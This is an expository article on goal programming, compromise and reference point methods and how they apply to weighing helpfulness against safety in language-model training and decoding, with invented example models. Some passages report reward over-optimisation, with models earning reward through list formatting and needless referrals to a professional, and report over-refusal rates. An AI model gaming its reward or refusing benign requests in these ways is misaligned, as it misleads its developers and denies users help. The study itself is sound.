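# Ideal-point and compromise programming methods for trading off multiple AI values

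## Comparing options by their distance from an ideal

Ideal-point methods are ways to choose among options that differ in more than one respect. The user writes down the best possible score in each respect, measures how far each option falls short of that combination, and picks the option with the smallest overall distance. Some versions use a chosen target instead of the best possible score. The main methods are goal programming, compromise programming, TOPSIS and VIKOR.

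All four belong to multiple criteria decision making, a branch of operations research. *Multiple Criteria Decision Making, Multiattribute Utility Theory* (Wallenius, Dyer and colleagues, 2008) describes the usual setting as one in which a decision maker chooses from a set of alternatives on the basis of two or more criteria. The decision maker may be one person or a group that acts as one. Alternatives are the options being compared, and criteria are the measured respects in which they differ. The set may be a short list, such as possible sites for an airport, or infinite, as in the design of an engineering component. AI developers face both kinds. A company deciding which of several finished models to release has a short list, while training is a search through a practically endless set of possible models.

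### Why the scores alone do not choose

One option is rarely best on every criterion. Goetzmann's *The Power of Compromise* gives the example of a driver who wants a quick, cheap route. Motorways are often fastest but have tolls, while town roads are free but slow, so usually no route is both the fastest and the cheapest.

A language model that people can use safely has to answer ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones, but caution about harmful requests can lead it to refuse harmless ones too. Developers therefore measure its responses to each kind of request separately. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for instance, lists separate results for harmful and benign requests.

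Three language models, Ash, Birch and Cedar, serve as a running example. Their scores are invented. Helpfulness is the percentage of benign requests that a model answers well, and safety is the percentage of harmful requests that it refuses.

| Model | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Ash | 96 | 70 |
| Birch | 90 | 74 |
| Cedar | 80 | 80 |

One alternative dominates another if it matches or beats it on every criterion and beats it on at least one. A decision maker can discard a dominated alternative without deciding which criterion matters more. The non-dominated alternatives make up the Pareto front.

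All three models in the example are on the front, so none can be discarded. Birch scores 4 points higher than Ash on safety and 6 points lower on helpfulness. Cedar scores 6 points higher than Birch on safety and 10 points lower on helpfulness, which puts it 10 points above Ash on safety and 16 points below it on helpfulness. The table alone gives no reason to prefer any of them.

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured how often 21 open-weight language models refused benign prompts and how often they complied with harmful ones. The two failure rates were almost uncorrelated across models (r = −0.032), so a model that refuses more is not in general safer. On OR-Bench, a benchmark of borderline prompts, Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of benign prompts and complied with 0.30% of harmful ones. Qwen-2.5-7B dominates it because both of its rates were lower, at 0.80% and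 0.16%. This verdict is a little fragile, since the second gap is small and the audit's two AI judges often disagreed about what counted as harmful compliance. Both models dominate Airavata-7B, which had rates of 40.70% and 11.70%, by a wide margin.

That still leaves three of the five models for which the audit gives detailed figures. Falcon-3-7B complied with no harmful prompts but refused 9.47% of benign ones. DeepSeek-R1-7B had the lowest rate of needless refusals, 0.26%, but complied with 29.71% of harmful prompts. Few people would accept some 29 points more harmful compliance than Qwen's in return for half a point fewer needless refusals, but that judgement depends on how much one failure matters relative to the other, which dominance does not take into account.

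An exchange rate, the number of points of one criterion that the method treats as worth one point of another, settles such cases. If one point of safety is worth two of helpfulness, Cedar's 6 extra points of safety over Birch count as 12 points of helpfulness and outweigh the 10 it gives up, but at one for one they do not. Yu and Leitmann (1974), in *Compromise Solutions, Domination Structures, and Salukvadze's Solution*, call this rate a trade-off ratio. They add that it may vary in reality, though analysts often treat it as constant, and that setting it correctly in advance is very difficult.

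### The ideal, the target and the shortfall

In distance methods, the analyst describes what a perfect result would look like instead of deciding what a point of safety is worth.

The ideal point combines the best value that any option achieves on each criterion. Among Ash, Birch and Cedar it is (96, 80), which is Ash's helpfulness score and Cedar's safety score. No model has both. Usually no option reaches the ideal point, because one that did would match or beat the others on every criterion and there would be no trade-off to make. The decision maker can also set the ideal without reference to the options' scores, here most naturally at (100, 100).

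The anti-ideal point combines the worst values among the alternatives compared, here (80, 70). The documentation of DESDEO, a software package for multiobjective optimisation, defines the similar nadir point as the worst values on the Pareto front. The two points coincide in this example because every model is on the front. A fourth model worse than Birch on both criteria could lower the anti-ideal point but would not change the nadir.

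A target is a level that the decision maker asks for, and it need not be the best possible. A company might require a safety score of 75 and be content with anything above it. The idea comes partly from the economist Herbert Simon, who argued in the 1950s that people "satisfice", meaning that they try to satisfy goals rather than maximise a utility function.

A shortfall is how far an alternative falls below the ideal or the target on one criterion. The shortfalls from the ideal point (96, 80) are as follows.

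| Model | Helpfulness shortfall | Safety shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Ash | 0 | 10 |
| Birch | 6 | 6 |
| Cedar | 16 | 0 |

Against the safety target of 75, Ash falls short by 5 and Birch by 1, and Cedar meets it.

Ideals and targets are appealing partly because people find levels easier to think about than weights. Goetzmann cites the decision theorist Andrzej Wierzbicki, who reported in 1986 that average users of decision software did not understand weighting coefficients well. A manager can discuss a target such as "at least 75% of harmful requests refused." However, an ideal or a target does not remove the need for an exchange rate. Someone still has to decide whether Ash's 10 missing points of safety are worse than Cedar's 16 missing points of helpfulness, or the calculation will apply an exchange rate that nobody chose.

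### Five choices that every method makes

To get from a table of scores to a single winner, the user of any of these methods has to settle five things:

1. The reference point from which to measure. It can be an ideal point that comes from the alternatives themselves, an ideal from outside, or a target.
2. The normalization, which is the rescaling of the criteria so that their scores can be combined. Percentages and dollars obviously need it. Two percentages may need it too, since helpfulness in the example spans 16 points and safety only 10.
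3. The weights. A weight is a number that multiplies a criterion's normalized score or shortfall.
4. The distance formula, which turns the separate shortfalls into one total, for instance by adding them or by counting only the largest.
5. The list of alternatives. When the best and worst scores come from the list, a newcomer can move the reference point, and with it the order of the models that were already there.

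Mathematicians call this operation a scalarization because it turns several objectives into one number to be optimised. Like the weights, each of the other four choices can change how much helpfulness the method will give up for a point of safety, though only the weights look like a statement about values. Yu and Leitmann noted that changing the scale of a criterion has the same effect as changing its weight, and they called this a defect that users should be aware of. They also pointed out that a compromise solution implicitly compares the criteria with one another through its formula, and that this is sometimes not acceptable.

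### A short history, and a second meaning of "ideal point"

According to Steuer and Zionts, in *Short MCDM History*, Charnes, Cooper and Ferguson published the essence of goal programming in 1955, and the name first appeared in a 1961 book by Charnes and Cooper. Po-Lung Yu introduced compromise solutions in 1973, in *A Class of Solutions for Group Decision Problems*, for groups whose members want different things. At Yu's "utopia point" every member gets their best outcome, and the "group regret" of a decision is its distance from that point. A year later Yu and Leitmann treated the members of a group and the criteria of a single person as interchangeable, since the mathematics is the same. In 1981 Hwang and Yoon published TOPSIS, which uses the distance from the anti-ideal point as well as from the ideal. VIKOR grew out of Serafim Opricović's doctoral work of 1979, although its name dates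 from 1990. These methods are similar, and Wierzbicki, in *Reference Point Methods in Vector Optimization and Decision Support*, suggests that the later reference point approaches might be seen as a generalization of goal programming.

Psychologists use "ideal point" differently, to mean a person's most preferred position. Clyde Coombs used it this way in work that began to appear in 1950. The University of Michigan's *ABCD Animation* describes one of his early examples, cups of coffee with increasing amounts of sugar. A person who likes two teaspoons best will like a cup less the further it is from two, whether it has too little sugar or too much. Busing (2010) describes this geometrically in *Advances in multidimensional unfolding*, where moving away from the ideal point in any direction lowers the preference.

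The difference matters for AI values. Tversky's (1992) memoir of his former teacher, *Clyde Hamilton Coombs*, contrasts attributes such as money, which people simply want more of, with attributes such as temperature, where most people prefer some middle level and that level varies from person to person. Helpfulness and safety, as the example measures them, are like money, since refusing more harmful requests is always better. The length and warmth of an answer are more like temperature. No single ideal for them suits everyone, which is why some reward models for language models give each user a separate ideal point. In decision methods, by contrast, the ideal point is normally a corner that no alternative can overshoot.

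### Rewards in the training of language models

Wallenius and colleagues worried that researchers in other fields who adopt these tools may not know the existing methods and may reinvent them. Language model training is a natural place to look for this, because it also has to combine several values into one number.

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the technique of that name in three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect people's judgements about which of two answers is better and use them to train a reward model, a second language model with an extra output layer that gives one score to a whole answer. Finally, the first model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

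The reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt. Its training minimises

−log σ(r₊ − r₋),

where r₊ is the score of the answer that people preferred, r₋ is the score of the other, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The quantity shrinks as the preferred answer pulls ahead. Only the difference between the scores enters the formula, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing. A learned reward therefore has no natural zero, and this formula gives it no ceiling either, which is awkward for anyone who wants to measure a distance from the best possible reward.

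With several rewards, say one for helpfulness and one for safety, the usual course is to add them up. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) gives the standard formula:

r_sum = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ,

in which each w is a weight and each r a reward. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, compares this sum with the sums for other answers that the model has written to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the sums spread. Most of the five choices are already here under other names. The weights are explicit, addition is the formula, division by the spread is a normalization, and the group of sampled answers is the list of alternatives. The missing piece is an ideal, since the algorithm measures each answer from the group's average.

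Adding rewards before normalizing them loses information. With equal weights, an answer that scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety has the same sum as one that scores 0 and 1, so training treats the two alike. *GDPO* (2026) identified this as a weakness of GRPO with several rewards and proposed normalizing each reward separately before combining them.

A developer can also blend the values one step earlier, by training a single reward model on both kinds of judgement. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 small reward models, some on helpfulness comparisons only, some on harmlessness comparisons only and some on both. They found that the mixed models often did worse than the specialised ones. On 13 of the 17 helpfulness tasks, the mixed models' average accuracy was within three points of that of the helpfulness-only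 models, including on adversarial tasks where the harmlessness-only models did far better. No weight in the training formula had specified that the mixed models should be so close to the helpfulness-only ones on those tasks. The models came from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, which are far smaller than current commercial systems, and the same blend might give different results at scale.

The alternative is to keep the judgements separate. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) builds on Safe RLHF, a 2023 framework in which annotators compare the same answers twice, once for how well they address the prompt and once for how harmless they are. The developers then have to decide openly how to combine the two sets of comparisons.

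## Goal programming: minimising shortfalls from targets

Goal programming, the oldest of the four methods, combines separate judgements by setting a target for each, such as 88 for helpfulness and 75 for safety, and picking the alternative that comes closest to meeting them all. *Goal Programming and Multiple Objective Optimizations (Part I)* (Charnes and Cooper, 1975) describes the aim as meeting the goals "as closely as possible". Versions of the method differ mainly in how they measure closeness.

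### Deviation variables

For each criterion i, the analyst writes

fᵢ(x) + nᵢ − pᵢ = tᵢ,

where x is an alternative, fᵢ(x) is its score and tᵢ is the target. The two deviation variables, nᵢ and pᵢ, are never negative. The first is the amount by which the score falls below the target, and the second is the amount by which it exceeds it. Birch scores 90 for helpfulness against a target of 88, so n is 0 and p is 2. For safety it scores 74 against 75, so n is 1 and p is 0.

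The analyst then decides which deviations are unwanted, using the rule given in González-Pachón and Romero's *Goal Programming* (2010). If more is better, as with helpfulness and safety, only the shortfall n is unwanted. If less is better, as with cost, only the excess p is unwanted. If the decision maker wants an exact level, as someone might for the length of an answer, both are unwanted.

Using two variables for each deviation made the method computable. In *Optimal Estimation of Executive Compensation by Linear Programming* (1955), Charnes, Cooper and Ferguson wanted a formula for executive pay at a division of General Electric. The formula had to satisfy conditions set in advance, such as the signs of some coefficients, which ordinary regression could not handle. As González-Pachón and Romero recount, least squares with such conditions was a quadratic problem that nobody could solve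 in the mid-1950s. Charnes, Cooper and Ferguson instead minimised the sum of the absolute deviations |t − f(x)|.

An absolute value is not linear either, but n + p equals |t − f(x)| as long as one of the two variables is zero. Minimising the sum ensures this, because if both were positive, lowering them by the same amount would reduce the sum and keep the equation true. Replacing the absolute value with n + p turns the problem into a linear program, one with a linear objective and linear constraints, which existing methods could already solve.

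Charnes and Cooper's 1961 book, which gave goal programming its name, applied it to linear programs that have no solution. One machine-loading example has two limits, 3x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 12 and 5x₁ ≤ 10, and two requirements, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 8 and x₂ − x₁ ≥ 4. The first limit keeps x₁ + x₂ at 6 or below, so no plan can reach 8. Charnes and Cooper kept the limits and turned the requirements into goals. The plan with the smallest total shortfall is x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 6, which meets the second goal and misses the first by 2.

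Neither of these works dealt with a person weighing several aims, but an early application by the engineer J. P. Ignizio did. In the early 1960s he used goal programming to place antennas for the Saturn/Apollo moon mission. Colapinto, Jayaraman and Marsiglio (2015), in *Multi-criteria decision analysis with goal programming in engineering, management and social sciences*, repeat a 1991 judgement that goal programming is the most widely used technique in its field.

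### Adding the shortfalls

Weighted goal programming minimises the sum

Σ (αᵢnᵢ + βᵢpᵢ),

where α and β are weights, with a weight of zero for any deviation that is not unwanted. With equal weights and only shortfalls counted, the three models come out as follows.

| Model | Helpfulness shortfall (target 88) | Safety shortfall (target 75) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Birch | 0 | 1 | 1 |
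| Cedar | 8 | 0 | 8 |

Birch wins comfortably. Safety would have to weigh more than eight times as much as helpfulness before Cedar overtook it.

While a model is below both targets, a one-point gain in helpfulness offsets a one-point loss in safety. Points above a target do not reduce the total. Ash beats its helpfulness target by 8 points, but this does not offset its 5-point safety shortfall. If the analyst also gives a weight to the surplus, p, then exceeding a target counts against a model. Cedar's total would rise from 8 to 13 because it refuses more harmful requests than the company asked for, which makes no sense for a criterion where more is always better.

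Every missing point also adds the same penalty, however far the score is from the target. González-Pachón and Romero call this a very strong assumption. Charnes and Cooper showed how to relax it by writing a penalty made of several straight segments as a sum of absolute values. Linear programming still works if the penalty gets steeper with distance from the target. Suppose each missing point of safety adds 1 to the penalty down to a score of 72, and 3 below that. The penalty for Ash's shortfall is then 9 instead of 5, and Ash falls behind Cedar.

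The penalty can also be flat over a range. In a model for the US Coast Guard, monitoring any percentage of oil transfers from 20% to 40% carried the same penalty. The penalty curve was based partly on an assumed relation between monitoring and spills and partly on the managers' preferences.

A more basic objection is that shortfalls in different units cannot be meaningfully added. Suppose the company also wants answers within 800 milliseconds. A model that takes 900 misses by 100, which is twenty times Ash's safety shortfall, but in seconds the same miss is 0.1. The usual fix is to divide each deviation by its target. The miss is then 12.5% in either unit, and Ash's safety shortfall is 6.7%.

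Percentage scaling fails when a target is zero, as González-Pachón and Romero note, and zero is a natural target for harmful answers. The result can also depend on whether the analyst measures a criterion by successes or failures. With safety as the percentage of harmful requests refused, the totals are 6.7% for Ash, 1.3% for Birch and 9.1% for Cedar. The company could instead record the percentage that a model fails to refuse, with a target of at most 25. Ash still misses the target by 5 points, but this is now 20% of the target, so Ash drops from second place to last although no model has changed.

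### Putting the goals in strict order

Lexicographic goal programming ranks the goals instead of weighting them. The program first minimises the shortfall on the most important goal, then uses lower goals only to break ties. Charnes and Cooper express this ranking with "preemptive" weights, chosen so that no multiple of a lower weight exceeds a higher one. If safety ranks above helpfulness, no gain in helpfulness can make up for a model falling even one point short of the safety target.

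Suppose safety comes first, with a target of 74. Birch and Cedar both meet it, and Birch then wins on the helpfulness target of 88. With a safety target of 75, Birch is one point short and Cedar wins, although it is 10 points less helpful. That one-point shortfall may be noise. If the safety test contained 500 requests, the standard error of Birch's score would be about two points, so a second test could easily reverse the choice. Ogryczak and Lahoda (1992), in *Aspiration/Reservation-Based Decision Support*, report that under reasonable assumptions lexicographic models are stable when the targets change, but the example shows that they may not be when there are only a few options.

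Strict priorities can also make the lower goals irrelevant. Cedar wins on safety alone, so the helpfulness target has no effect, and Cedar would still win if it answered only 20% of benign requests well. This seems to be common in practice. González-Pachón and Romero cite a 1989 check by Amador and Romero of more than twenty published applications. In all but one, at least one priority level was redundant, meaning it had no effect on the result. About half had two or more redundant levels, and over a quarter of all goals were redundant.

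González-Pachón and Romero blame careless modelling, such as using too many priority levels or setting the top-priority targets so high that only one alternative comes closest to meeting them. They recommend weights for anyone willing to give up a little of the first goal for a lot of the second. Their reply is fair, but it suggests that a strict priority order suits fewer decisions than its users have supposed.

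### Counting only the largest shortfall

Minimax goal programming minimises a number D that no weighted shortfall may exceed. With targets of 88 and 75, the largest shortfalls are 5 for Ash, 1 for Birch and 8 for Cedar, so Birch is again the best option.

With more ambitious targets, this form and the weighted one give different results. If the targets are 95 and 79, Ash falls short by 0 and 9, Birch by 5 and 5, and Cedar by 15 and 0. Ash has the smallest sum, 9 against Birch's 10, but Birch has the smallest maximum, 5. González-Pachón and Romero see the two forms as opposite extremes. The weighted form gives the best aggregate result but can leave one goal far short of its target, while the minimax form gives the most balanced result but sometimes a poor aggregate.

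An extended version combines them by minimising (1 − λ)D + λ × (sum of weighted shortfalls), where the user sets λ between 0 and 1. Ash scores 9 for every λ because it has only one shortfall. Birch scores 5 + 5λ, so it wins when λ is below 0.8. Which model the company releases therefore depends on whether λ is above or below 0.8, and few people could say in advance which side their own λ is on.

*Comments on properties of the minmax solutions in goal programming* (2001) points out that minimax goal programming is the same as the Chebyshev version of compromise programming when the target is the ideal point.

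### Satisficing

The usual philosophical justification for goal programming is Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing. INFORMS, a professional society for operations research, describes the 1955 method as in line with this idea, although the early history suggests that computing influenced the design at least as much.

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon saw no evidence that people facing complex choices carry out the calculations that classical economic theory requires. He proposed a simpler scale with only two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory, separated by an aspiration level. A person selling a house might regard $15,000 as acceptable and anything above it as satisfactory.

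Simon himself raised the objection that a rational seller would prefer an offer of $25,000 to one of $16,000, even if both are satisfactory. One of his answers was that offers may come one at a time, so the seller must accept or reject each before seeing the next. Another was that the two-valued scale may approximate a finer one on which extra money matters less and less. An aspiration level can also shorten a search. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game allow about 10²⁴ variations. By looking for clearly won positions instead of evaluating everything, he needed to examine fewer than 100 variations in each of two positions he tried.

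These arguments are weaker for a company that already has the scores of Ash, Birch and Cedar, because it has no later offers to wait for and nothing left to search. The arguments fit training better, since each further candidate model costs money to produce. Some designs for language models and AI agents now deliberately include aspiration levels.

### Dominated winners

Goal programming can select an option that is merely good enough, as Simon's house seller does. Suppose the company sets easy targets of 85 and 70, and a fourth model scores exactly 85 and 70. Its total shortfall is zero, but so are those of Ash and Birch, which both dominate it. The three models tie under the formula, so a solver may return any of them.

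Even when one target is out of reach, goal programming can return a solution that is worse than an available alternative. Ogryczak and Lahoda give an example with two quantities where less is better, such as cost and delay. The best attainable combinations lie on a straight line from (1, 2) to (2, 1). With a target of 0 for the first quantity, which is out of reach, and 3 for the second, which is too easy, goal programming returns (1, 3), although (1, 2) is just as good on the first quantity and better on the second.

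Specialists argued over this and other weaknesses during the 1980s. *An assessment of some criticisms of goal programming* (1985) describes the method as a topic of much controversy in the journal where the paper appeared. Min and Storbeck (1991) defended the method, arguing that much of the criticism rested on "confusions and misconceptions" about the theory, though they accepted that some might be valid. On dominated solutions, González-Pachón and Romero think the critics made "a mountain out of a molehill", because small additions solve the problem. Hannan published a test for whether a solution is dominated in 1980, and a year later Masud and Hwang added a final priority level that maximises the sum of the wanted deviations.

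In the example, Ash exceeds the easy targets by 11 points in total, Birch by 9 and the newcomer by 0, so the extra level picks Ash. The repair works in that the winner is no longer dominated. The result still depends on how safety is weighted against helpfulness, because Ash beats Birch only if a surplus point of safety is worth no more than 1.5 points of helpfulness.

Lewandowski and Wierzbicki (1988), in *Aspiration Based Decision Analysis and Support Part I*, raise a more basic objection. If people satisfice because a problem is too complex to optimise, that reason no longer holds once a computer program can optimise it. If they stop at "good enough" by choice, they should know how much they are giving up, and they can't learn that from goal programming. Lewandowski and Wierzbicki accept that someone may have good reason to choose a dominated option when the list of criteria is incomplete,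 but they would want the choice to be deliberate rather than an accident of the method, which seems reasonable. A company might, for instance, prefer a slightly worse model whose behaviour is easier to predict.

### The reference point method

Andrzej Wierzbicki's reference point method keeps the targets but tries to exceed them where possible. In *A Mathematical Basis for Satisficing Decision Making*, Wierzbicki (1980) explains it with an idealised organisation in which a boss sets a target for every objective and a staff prepares plans. If the targets are out of reach, the staff proposes the closest plan. If they are only just attainable, it delivers exactly what the boss asked for. If they can be exceeded, the staff decides how to distribute the surplus. It never proposes a dominated plan. The boss can accept the plan or change the targets and ask again.

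An achievement function represents the staff's preferences. In a simple version, each criterion gets the value

aᵢ = vᵢnᵢ − uᵢpᵢ,

where v and u are positive weights and u is usually much the smaller. The program minimises the largest of these values and uses their sum to break ties. Ogryczak (2001), in *On goal programming formulations of the reference point method*, sets out the formal link. This is minimax goal programming with two changes, a negative weight on overachievement and a rule for ties. Together they guarantee that the winner is never dominated, whatever the targets.

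With the easy targets of 85 and 70, v = 1 and u = 0.1, Birch's surpluses of 5 and 4 give −0.5 and −0.4, so its largest value is −0.4. Ash's surpluses of 11 and 0 give −1.1 and 0, so its largest value is 0, the same as the newcomer's. Cedar's is 5. Birch wins because its largest value is the lowest, whereas Masud and Hwang's extra priority level picked Ash. Both repairs exclude the dominated model, but Masud and Hwang's adds up each model's surpluses, while this one compares the smallest surpluses first.

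Ogryczak also explains that the two approaches differ in how they treat an outcome that hits every target exactly. In classical goal programming, no outcome can be better than this one, even one that dominates it. The reference point method assumes only that it is better than any outcome that misses at least one target.

This still lets a surplus make up for a shortfall in some cases. Suppose two models both miss a truthfulness target by one point. The first meets its safety and helpfulness targets exactly, while the second also misses safety by one point but beats helpfulness by 10. With v = 1, both have a largest value of 1, so the ranking depends on the sums. These are 1 for the first model and 2 − 10u for the second, so the second ranks higher if u is above 0.1. Anyone who regards the safety target as a firm commitment would reject that result. Ogryczak describes versions that avoid it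 by minimising all the shortfalls before counting any surplus.

The weights can come from a second set of levels, so the decision maker doesn't have to name them directly. Lewandowski and Wierzbicki let the decision maker name a reservation level, which an outcome must reach, and an aspiration level, which it should reach if possible. Each score is rescaled so that the reservation level becomes 0 and the aspiration level becomes 1, and an alternative's overall value is its lowest rescaled score. If the two levels are 78 and 88 for helpfulness and 70 and 75 for safety, a point of safety counts for as much as two points of helpfulness. The overall values are then 0.8 for Birch, 0.2 for Cedar and 0 for Ash.

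Wierzbicki regarded such details as secondary, and proved that for suitable achievement functions the boss can reach any non-dominated outcome just by moving the targets. The proof supports that view when a person looks at each result, revises the targets and runs the program again, but a company that sets its targets once and accepts the first answer doesn't have that control. With targets of 85 and 70, its choice between releasing Ash and Birch would depend on how somebody had chosen to count the surplus.

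## Targets and thresholds in AI systems

Managers used goal programming to find plans close to their targets. AI developers have a further reason to use targets, because pushing a measured reward as high as possible can make a language model worse, a problem researchers call over-optimisation. A reward model only approximates what people prefer, so training can produce answers that score well without being good. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, cites experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which optimising against an imperfect reward model eventually lowered performance as measured by a stronger one.

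### Stopping where a reward stops being useful

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) studied over-optimisation with two rewards at once. They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely a reply's wording matched a human reply, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. They used an average of several other measures of text quality and diversity in place of human ratings.

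When they trained on either reward alone, this average rose and then fell. They called the reward level at the peak the "proxy point". Fitting a surface to the results for both rewards gave different proxy points, which worked better as thresholds than those found one reward at a time. They then compared four ways of using these thresholds.

| Version | Reward below its threshold | Reward above its threshold |
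|---|---|---|
| At least | Training gives it more weight | Its weight falls, and it may drift higher |
| Exactly | Training gives it more weight | Its weight can turn negative, which pushes it back down |
| At most | Training maximises it as usual | Training pushes it back down |
| Squared distance | The penalty grows with the square of the gap | The same |

The last version is goal programming with squared deviations, and it still needs weights that somebody sets by hand. The "at least" and "exactly" versions learn their weights, which are Lagrange multipliers that the algorithm raises while the model misses a threshold and lowers once the model meets it. Both versions keep the model as close to the original as the thresholds allow, using KL divergence to measure how much the two models' probability distributions differ.

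These two versions gave the best results, with "exactly" slightly ahead at the end. Thresholds 10% too low made the model improve faster at first but level off sooner, while thresholds 10% too high brought over-optimisation back. The thresholds therefore have to be fairly accurate, and finding them requires some access to the true objective, in practice through human evaluators. A later paper, *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), applied the method to a reward model built from a language model and used a "gold" model instead of people to find the proxy point.

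### Flattening the reward above a reference level

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, did without that search. They replaced each reward r with

u = log σ(r − r_ref),

where σ is the squeezing function from reward model training and r_ref is the reward of a reference answer to the same prompt. If the reward model is right, σ(r − r_ref) is the probability that a person would prefer the new answer to the reference. Wang and colleagues call an answer "good" if it wins that comparison, so u is the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good.

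Far below the reference level, u rises almost one for one with r, but above it, u soon flattens. Raising r from 4 below the reference to 2 below adds about 1.9 to u, while raising it from 2 above to 4 above adds about 0.1. This is close to goal programming's sum of shortfalls, with the sharp corner at the target smoothed out. The curve never becomes completely flat, so a dominated answer can't tie with the one that dominates it.

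Adding the logarithms of probabilities corresponds to multiplying the probabilities. The sum of the transformed rewards is therefore the log-probability that an answer is good on every criterion, provided that the judgements on different criteria are independent for a given prompt and answer. In this sense the sum behaves like a logical AND. Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of being good on each of two criteria, and another has chances of 45% and 99%. Their raw rewards add up to the same total, but their transformed rewards add up to different totals, which correspond to an 81% chance of being good on both criteria for the first answer and about 45% for the second.

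However, it is a soft AND, because a strong score can make up for a weak one. An answer with chances of 50% and 98% narrowly beats one with 69% on both.

Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model on helpfulness and harmlessness. The transformed rewards gave better results than the best weighted sum of raw rewards at every distance from the original model. In tests with a single reward, the transformed rewards also reduced formatting everything as a list and telling people to consult a professional, two behaviors that earn reward without improving the answer. Neither subtracting the reference nor applying the curve helped on its own.

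The developer chooses the reference level. For harmlessness alone, Wang and colleagues used a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness alone, they used the 85th percentile of the starting model's own answers. When they combined the two in reinforcement learning, they set the helpfulness reference at the 75th percentile, because a weight of 0.6 on helpfulness had worked best for the raw rewards. They acknowledge that the reference level acts like a weight. Moving either reference changes how much a gain in one reward counts relative to an equal gain in the other. For example, if an answer has a 90% chance of being good on helpfulness and 50% on harmlessness, a small gain in the harmlessness reward counts five times as much as an equal gain in the helpfulness reward.

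More recent work also shifts effort away from rewards with little room to improve. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* reweights rewards during training by how saturated they are, mainly for mathematical reasoning. Several of its comparisons use only one training run per configuration.

### Maximising one reward subject to thresholds on the others

A company can also maximise helpfulness among the models that meet a safety threshold. For Ash, Birch and Cedar, the threshold settles the choice.

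| Required safety score | Most helpful model that qualifies |
|---|---|
| 70 or lower | Ash |
| Above 70, up to 74 | Birch |
| Above 74, up to 80 | Cedar |
| Above 80 | None |

Each threshold implies an exchange rate. If the company instead chose the option with the highest value of helpfulness plus λ times safety, Ash would win for λ below 1.5, Birch between 1.5 and about 1.67, and Cedar above that. Requiring a safety score of 72 selects Birch, as would valuing a point of safety at 1.6 points of helpfulness. Few people who agreed to 72 would realise that they had accepted such a narrow range of exchange rates.

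SITAlign, which *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) introduced, applies this rule while a language model is writing, without retraining it. Its designers cite Simon's satisficing as their inspiration. Before each token (a word or part of a word), the method looks for the next-token distribution π that solves

maximise E[Q₁(z)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)
subject to E[Qᵢ(z)] ≥ tᵢ for i = 2, …, N.

Here z is a possible next token, and Qᵢ(z) is the reward on criterion i that the finished answer can expect if z comes next. The original model's distribution is π₀, β sets the penalty for departing from it, and tᵢ is the threshold for criterion i. The solution multiplies the original probability of each token by

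exp[(Q₁(z) + λ₂Q₂(z) + … + λ_N Q_N(z)) / β]

and rescales the results to add up to 1. Each λ is again a Lagrange multiplier, and it is zero when the answer meets that threshold with room to spare.

Solving for the multipliers exactly at every token would take too long, so SITAlign uses a quadratic approximation with a direct formula. It considers ten candidate tokens at a time and estimates Q by having a baseline model complete the answer from each one. The paper bounds the loss from these approximations, but the bound applies to a combined measure of reward and constraint violation, so it doesn't guarantee that every answer meets the thresholds.

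To choose a harmlessness threshold, the designers generated answers to prompts from a safety dataset, sorted them by reward and asked GPT-4 which were harmless. The rewards ran from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged about 90% of the answers above −12 harmless, so they set the threshold there. In the main experiments, they chose thresholds at which GPT-4 judged that answers won or tied against the baseline model half the time on the constrained criterion. This gave −12 for harmlessness and −0.5 for humour.

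SITAlign was compared with single-reward decoding and with MOD, which maximises a weighted combination of rewards. SITAlign's win-tie rate for helpfulness was 22.3% higher than MOD's with harmlessness as the constraint, and about 10% higher with humour as the constraint. However, MOD scored higher on the constrained criteria, so SITAlign didn't dominate it. As intended, SITAlign gave up harmlessness above the threshold in exchange for helpfulness. The comparison therefore favours it only if that extra harmlessness is worth little.

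That premise has some support, since raising the threshold further soon stopped improving the harmlessness win-tie rate. But GPT-4 still judged about one in ten answers above −12 to be not harmless. Of two answers scoring −13 and −11, only the first adds to the pressure for a safer continuation, although nothing suggests that they differ much in harm.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) makes the exchange rate between helpfulness and harmfulness explicit. Its method, LARA, scores answers by r − λc, where r is a helpfulness reward and c a harmfulness cost. It uses one λ for all prompts, computed from a small calibration set and the chosen limit on average cost. The paper calls λ a "shadow price for harmfulness". For a three-billion-parameter Llama model, λ was 0.6. Smaller values broke the limit, and larger ones reduced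 helpfulness more than the limit required. Safe RLHF, which applies the same kind of limit during training, still achieved a better balance between helpfulness and harmlessness.

Their experiments also raise a doubt about using GPT models as judges. When GPT-4o-mini rated the answers, its helpfulness and harmlessness scores had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for scores from separate reward and cost models, and changing λ barely affected its ratings. SITAlign used a different model, GPT-4, for both its thresholds and its evaluation. If GPT-4 also fails to separate the two criteria, SITAlign's win-tie rates are weaker evidence about the trade-off than they appear.

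### Limits on averages and limits on every answer

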